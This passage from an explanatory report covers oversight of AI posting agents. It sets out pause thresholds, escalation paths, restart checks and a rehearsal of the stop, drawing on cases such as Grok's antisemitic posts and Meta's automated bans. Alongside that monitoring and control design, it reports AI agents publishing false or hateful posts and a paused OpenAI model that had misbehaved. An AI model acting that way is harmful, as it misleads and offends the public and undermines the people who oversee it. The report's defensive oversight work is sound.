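Before approving a restart, somebody should confirm four things:

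1. **The cause is known.** On the public holiday, the bus agent used the weekday timetable because its instructions didn't mention holidays.
2. **The fix works.** The agent now gives the right times for several holidays, and for ordinary days too.
3. **Staff have dealt with the harmful posts.** They have hidden or corrected the wrong notices, answered the passengers who received wrong replies, and deleted any waiting drafts with the same error.
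4. **The first posts will be limited.** The agent will publish slowly enough for somebody to check each post.

One successful test is weak evidence that a fix works, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. When OpenAI reran situations in which its paused model had misbehaved, it noted that the model didn't always attempt the same thing again. If a faulty agent repeats its mistake in 30% of runs, it will pass a single test 70% of the time, but ten independent tests in a row only about 3% of the time.

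OpenAI also turned the failures it had seen into permanent tests. The bus company could make the holiday question a test too, and run it after every change to the agent.

If staff can't find the cause, they can let the agent write drafts that are posted only if staff approve them. This restores some of the service and may produce another example of the fault without exposing the public to it.

After a false alarm, there may be nothing to fix. Once staff have confirmed that the fare notice was accurate, they can let the agent resume at normal speed. They should also exclude objections to that notice from the count, or they will trigger another pause within minutes.

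### Rehearsing the stop

The operator should test the pause before relying on it, starting with an account that has no real audience. Ramonov recommends concentrating on failures, such as cutting the network while a post is on its way, because a safeguard that has only ever handled successful posts is untested. A rehearsal for the bus company could include these tests:

| What staff do | What should happen |
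|---|---|
| Send the monitor a false spike | Posting stops and the alert reaches the right person |
| Tell the agent to post during the pause | The publishing service refuses |
| Schedule a post to go out during the pause | It stays in drafts, even after the restart |
| Cut the network while the agent is sending | No more than one copy appears |
| Disconnect the monitor | Within 15 minutes, new posts become drafts and staff get an alert |
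| Stop the agent from a phone | It stops without anyone touching the computer it runs on |
| Approve a restart | Only one trial post goes out in the first hour |

Staff should record how long posting takes to stop after a pause is triggered, and how many posts go out in that time. If the agent posts twenty times a minute, a 30-second delay lets through ten posts.

A shorter rehearsal on the real account, at a quiet time, is also worthwhile because that account may have connections the test account lacks, such as an old scheduling tool that still has permission to post. If the rehearsal includes revoking the access token, the person who can reconnect the account needs to be available.

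## People in the escalation path

An operator can involve a person before the pause and before the restart. In an alert-only system, the program sends a warning and a person decides whether to stop the agent. In a mixed system, the program stops the agent and a person decides when it can start again. A fully automatic system stops and restarts the agent without anyone's approval.

| | Alert only | Mixed | Fully automatic |
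|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the stop | Minutes to days, depending on who sees the alert | As soon as the signal passes the threshold | As soon as the signal passes the threshold |
| Most likely error | Harmful posts continue while the alert sits unread | A harmless account stays silent overnight | A faulty agent starts again |
| Cost | Somebody must be reachable at all hours | Somebody must be reachable, but a slow answer does less damage | Almost no staff time |
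| Accountability | A named person decides, unless nobody answers | The operator answers for the rule and a named person for the restart | The operator answers for the rules, but nobody has looked at the case |

The alert-only and mixed systems need the same people, but a slow answer has different results. If the supermarket's manager sleeps through an alert, a faulty agent keeps posting, whereas if she sleeps through a pause, the account goes quiet until morning. An incident does far more harm than a needless pause, so the supermarket should accept some quiet nights. But so few of the clustered account's alarms are real that most of them should only alert somebody.

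A fully automatic system costs the least to run, but it can keep restarting a faulty agent. Suppose the bus company's circuit breaker began a trial every hour without human approval. An agent that still drew 15 objections per 10,000 views would fail each trial at its fifth objection, after about 3,300 views on average. Eight failed trials in a night would add about 27,000 views of faulty posts, even with the breaker working as designed. Automatic restarts make more sense after a measurement fault, such as a stalled view counter, because the program can check that the counter is running again.

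### What a person can find out

A monitor has only the data its designer connected to it, while a person can also telephone the depot, read the news, or ask the complainant a question. This matters most when a campaign and a real complaint look alike. The allergy charity's members and the forum that dislikes vegan sausages would both send a burst of similar reports, many from people who don't follow the account. Somebody who understands food labels can usually tell the two apart in a minute by checking the recipe. A program could check the label too, but it would have difficulty judging whether a joke about umbrellas is cruel on the day of a flood.

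The Oversight Board's June 2026 decision *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* shows that enforcement can depend on reaching an employee. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers published two posts that placed a bullseye over a journalist's face, and Meta didn't review either promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, and they escalated the matter twice. After the second review, Meta permanently disabled the account.

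The journalist alleged that the account holder was also stalking her offline, which a count of complaints could not have shown. The Board noted that once she had reached her contacts, Meta presumably had as much chance as the Board to ask about the facts.

Human review was unreliable even then. In the first escalated review, reviewers removed a post that insulted the journalist but left both threats online. A target with no contacts at Meta would have had nobody to ask.

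People are also needed after an agent has been paused. The company still owes an apology and another way to travel to the wheelchair user whom the bus agent sent to an inaccessible stop.

### Nights, weekends and xAI's monitoring team

A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the hours in which an agent can post. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours takes 4.2 full-time employees, and more to cover holidays and illness, which is a large expense for one social media account.

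xAI promised such cover after Grok's "white genocide" answers of May 2025. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes the company's plan for a "24/7 monitoring team" to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed. Cheddar's *Grok chatbot focus on South African politics was unauthorized* reports the same promise.

Less than eight weeks later, by xAI's account, its staff noticed the "MechaHitler" posts only on the morning after the late-night update that caused them. The night team may not have existed or been effective, or it may have been working but Grok wrote few bad replies before dawn.

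That July, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), on Senator John Hickenlooper's website, asked whether xAI had followed its usual testing process for the May update. It also mentioned the extra checks xAI had promised afterwards. xAI doesn't appear to have answered publicly or said whether it ever set up the monitoring team.

### Reluctance to stop

Somebody who sees an alert may still decide to do nothing, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. In a business, the person watching the account often has a reason to keep it running. Pausing it for an afternoon stops the marketing manager's offers and lowers her figures, while most of the harm from a bad post falls on readers.

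Under the cost rule for pausing, the supermarket should stop the agent when the chance of an incident passes 4.8%. But if the manager feels only a tenth of the harm from a bad post, she will wait until it passes 33%.

The difference is small for the account with independent reports. The chance of an incident is 14% at 14 reports an hour and 44% at 15, so she would wait for just one more report. For the account with clustered reports, the chance never rises above about 10%, however many reports arrive in an hour, so she would never stop the agent. An automatic pause prevents her reluctance from delaying the stop, but it could still influence the decision to restart, which is a good reason to give that decision to somebody without sales targets.

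### Alert fatigue and deference to the machine

People who receive many false alarms begin to ignore real ones. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which volunteers did a demanding task while alarms sounded. In different groups, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the volunteers answered roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, and most of the others answered all of them or none.

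At a threshold of 12, about 20% of the supermarket's alerts are real. If its staff behaved like the volunteers, they would answer one alert in five and miss most of the real incidents. That is probably too pessimistic for an account with ten alerts a year, because someone who isn't busy with another task can look at the post. It is a more realistic worry for the clustered account, which would send nearly one alert a day at the same threshold.

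Repetition seems to make alert fatigue worse. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians whose software reminded them about patients' care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a visit, and 10% less likely with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats.

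The study was observational, so something else about those visits may explain part of the decline. Clinicians also see reminders all day, while an operator's staff may go weeks without an alert, so the percentages won't apply here. The finding about repeated alerts probably will, and it is easy to act on. The monitor should send one alert for each disputed post and update it, instead of sending another every time the count rises.

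Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's verdict, leads people to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to follow its wrong instructions. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some also had a computer aid that prompted them when something needed attention. The aid was usually right, though only the gauges were always right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students with only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed it was wrong.

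A reviewer who assumes that an agent is behaving well because no alert has arrived could miss the bus agent's wrong answer about step-free access, which is like missing an unflagged event. Leaving an accurate fare notice hidden because the program paused the account is like following a wrong instruction. The students had to work quickly and had little at stake, whereas a reviewer can spend ten minutes comparing a post with the timetable. Reviewers therefore shouldn't be expected to have error rates as high as 65%, but they would probably err in the same direction.

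One specialist quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. These experiments give that opinion some support. They don't show that an operator would do better without people, because none of them tested a chain with no people in it.

### Account bans and automated appeals at Meta

The closest evidence on escalation paths without people comes from Meta, though it concerns bans on human users rather than pauses of AI agents. In July 2026, The New York Times investigated the growing use of AI to ban accounts and handle appeals. Infobae republished the article in Spanish as *Qué ocurrió cuando Meta utilizó la IA para bloquear cuentas* (2026).

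Camille Hanson and her husband run an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta told her it would delete the accounts for fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she couldn't request another review. The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026) describes the appeal as automated.

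The Times asked Meta about five banned accounts. Meta concluded that it had banned two by mistake, including the Hansons', and one for a legitimate reason. Hackers had taken over the other two and used them to break Meta's child-safety rules. So four of the five owners had a good case for getting their accounts back.

One of the hacked accounts belonged to JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the US. Its owner, Athenia Rodney, lives in Atlanta. Shortly before the ban, Meta had warned her of suspicious logins from Seattle and Singapore. A person who read that warning alongside her appeal might well have suspected a hack. She sent identity documents, complained to regulators and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the account back only after the Times asked about it.

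Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, said the company's older AI tools had banned all five accounts, and that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. Meta measured these figures itself, and the articles give no underlying error rate. Even if the 13% figure is right, the new tools make 87 mistakes for every 100 that staff would have made, and the people affected still need a way to get them corrected.

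The problem continued into autumn. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) cites Canadian press reports that Jasmine Ault of Toronto lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September. Meta closed her appeal within minutes, and she could reach only chatbots. In Brazil, the journalist Emília Bizzotto had similar trouble after a hack, according to LatAm Journalism Review's *Meta's AI support leaves deplatformed journalists talking to a machine*.

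All these people went to the press or caught its attention, so their cases can't show how often automated appeals fail. The Oversight Board received more than 750 public comments on its June case, a larger but equally self-selected sample. Many commenters described bans they couldn't understand and appeals that Meta denied within moments.

The Board agreed with Meta's ban in that case but criticised how Meta handles bans in general. It argued that an appeal isn't effective if it runs "the same decision through the same automated process". It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and Meta to prioritise human review in edge cases. The Board offered these as guiding principles, not formal recommendations, because the case was its first on an account ban.

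The same reasoning applies to restarting an AI agent. If a second program checks only the complaint count that triggered the pause, it will produce the same result, whether or not there was a problem with the post. A useful review needs new information, such as the official timetable or an explanation from the person who complained.

The Board also objected that Meta had no penalty between stopping an Instagram user from broadcasting live and disabling the account. Meta had restricted live broadcasts from the account in this case ten times, with little apparent effect. The Board suggested a read-only period as a middle step, which is close to what a pause does to an AI agent.

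### A workable path

The bus company could use a mixed system with the deadlines below. The system would alert staff at 6 objections per 10,000 views and pause the agent at 10.

| Event | Who hears first | Time to respond | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert by day | The communications officer | 15 minutes | The agent slows to one post an hour, and the alert goes to the communications manager |
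| Alert by night | The control room, which is open while buses run | 15 minutes | The agent slows to one post an hour until somebody reads the alert |
| Automatic pause | The on-call officer, by telephone | 10 minutes | The call goes to the control room |
| Pause still unanswered | The control room, then the communications manager | 10 minutes each | The agent stays paused, and a fixed notice directs passengers to the timetable and a telephone number |

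An unanswered alert slows the agent instead of pausing it, because silence from the staff isn't evidence that a post is wrong. If complaints keep rising, the automatic pause stops the agent anyway. The system wakes staff only for a pause. For the supermarket's clustered account, the same rule would mean about 10 needless calls a year instead of 84, only some of them at night.

Adding people to the escalation path makes it more likely that someone will answer. If each person independently has a 60% chance of answering at night, 40% of pauses go unanswered with one person and 6.4% with three. The real figure for three people would be higher, because a staff party or a telephone fault can make all of them unreachable at once. The last step of the path therefore can't depend on a person.

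The alert should begin with the disputed post and the official information it can be checked against. A sample of the objections, including polite corrections, should come next, followed by the count, the baseline and a breakdown of who complained. The alert should also state whether the agent is still posting and when the alert will pass to the next person. Putting the post before the score might make reviewers less likely to defer to the program's assessment, since they have to form a view first, although nobody seems to have tested this on posting agents.

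Everyone on the path can stop the agent, but fewer people can restart it. After a false alarm, the control room can restart it if every disputed post matches the official timetable. After a real fault, restarting it requires both the communications officer and a technician who has tested the fix.

The log should record what people did as well as what the monitor measured. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, distinguishes recording that a review took place from showing what it involved. In its example, a doctor overrides an AI recommendation, and the question is whether the hospital could show, six months later, what the doctor saw, which version of the model was running, and what other information was available.

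For the bus company, this means saving the alert as the reviewer saw it, the agent's version, the decision and the reason for it. The log should also show when each person received and answered the alert. If a reviewer approves most restarts within ten seconds, she is probably trusting the program or trying to get back to sleep.

### A Saturday night at the bus company

At 11:50 PM, the agent posts that the last number 14 bus leaves the city centre at 12:40 AM. It has used an old timetable, and the last bus leaves at 12:10 AM.

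| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 12:20 AM | Regular passengers have corrected the post. There are 6 objections from 9,000 views, or 6.7 per 10,000, and an alert goes to the control room. |
| 12:35 AM | The controller is dealing with a breakdown and hasn't responded. The agent slows to one post an hour. |
| 12:45 AM | People waiting for the 12:40 have started to complain. There are 13 objections from 12,000 views, or 10.8 per 10,000. Posting stops, and the system telephones the on-call officer. |
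| 12:55 AM | The officer hasn't answered, so the call goes to the control room. |
| 12:57 AM | The controller answers and compares the post with the timetable. |
| 1:05 AM | She has saved and hidden the post, published a correction, and sent taxis to the stops where people are waiting. |
| 9:00 AM | The officer and a technician replace the old timetable and test the agent on several routes. |
| 10:00 AM | They approve a restart at one post an hour. |

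The detection delay is 55 minutes, and the controller needs another 20 minutes to deal with the passengers. If she had read the first alert, she could have corrected the post at about 12:25, while most people were still waiting for a bus that wasn't coming. The company might therefore also send night alerts to a second person who is already awake.

If the system had called the sleeping officer and done nothing else, the agent would have kept answering passengers from the old timetable, the post would have stayed up until morning, and the taxis probably wouldn't have come.

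A fully automatic system would also have stopped the agent at 12:45, but it might have begun a trial an hour later. Most passengers would have been in bed by then, so few would have objected. The agent would still have had the old timetable on Sunday night.

If the same pause had followed a hostile campaign against an accurate post, the controller could have restarted the agent at about 1 AM. If nobody had answered, the account would have missed a night of posts, which few people would have read.

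### What the law requires, and of whom

European law requires platforms to involve people in some decisions about accounts. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide users' complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automation alone. Article 20 also requires platforms to give reasons for these decisions and tell users about out-of-court dispute settlement.

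So if Instagram suspended the bus company's account in the EU, the company could ask for a review supervised by qualified staff. The Hansons, in Portugal, could rely on the same article, but Ault, in Canada, could not. "Supervision" might mean that a person reads each complaint, or only that staff oversee a system that reads them. Article 20(6) doesn't cover a company's decision to pause or restart its own agent.

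Article 12 of the same law, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, requires online services to let users choose a means of communication that doesn't rely solely on automated tools. A platform that offered EU users only a chatbot would have trouble meeting this requirement.

The EU's AI Act addresses operators, but its rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can monitor them, spot anomalies and stay aware of automation bias, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. People must also be able to halt a system with a "stop" button or something similar, as *Article 14*, a web page that reprints part of the provision, shows. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support,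 according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Neither article applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator.

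An agent that posts bus times or supermarket offers would not normally count as high-risk. An agent that a political campaign uses to influence how people vote might, because Annex III includes systems intended for that purpose. Most operators have no legal duty under Articles 14 and 26, but the articles are still a useful checklist.

X's rules cover more posting agents, although they are contract terms, not law. Its developer guidelines require every automated account to have a link to a human-managed account "for accountability and contact purposes", and *About automated account labels* also requires automated accounts to stay connected to a human-run one. The *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, make account holders responsible for what their automation does and require X's prior written approval for bots that write AI replies. From 9 October, *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026)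 extends users' responsibility to features that act autonomously on their behalf.

These rules give X and the public someone to contact when an agent misbehaves. They don't require that person to be available while the agent is posting, to read complaints within a set time, or to be able to pause the agent. The guidelines do tell developers to stop contacting any user who says "stop", but the agent can still post to everyone else.
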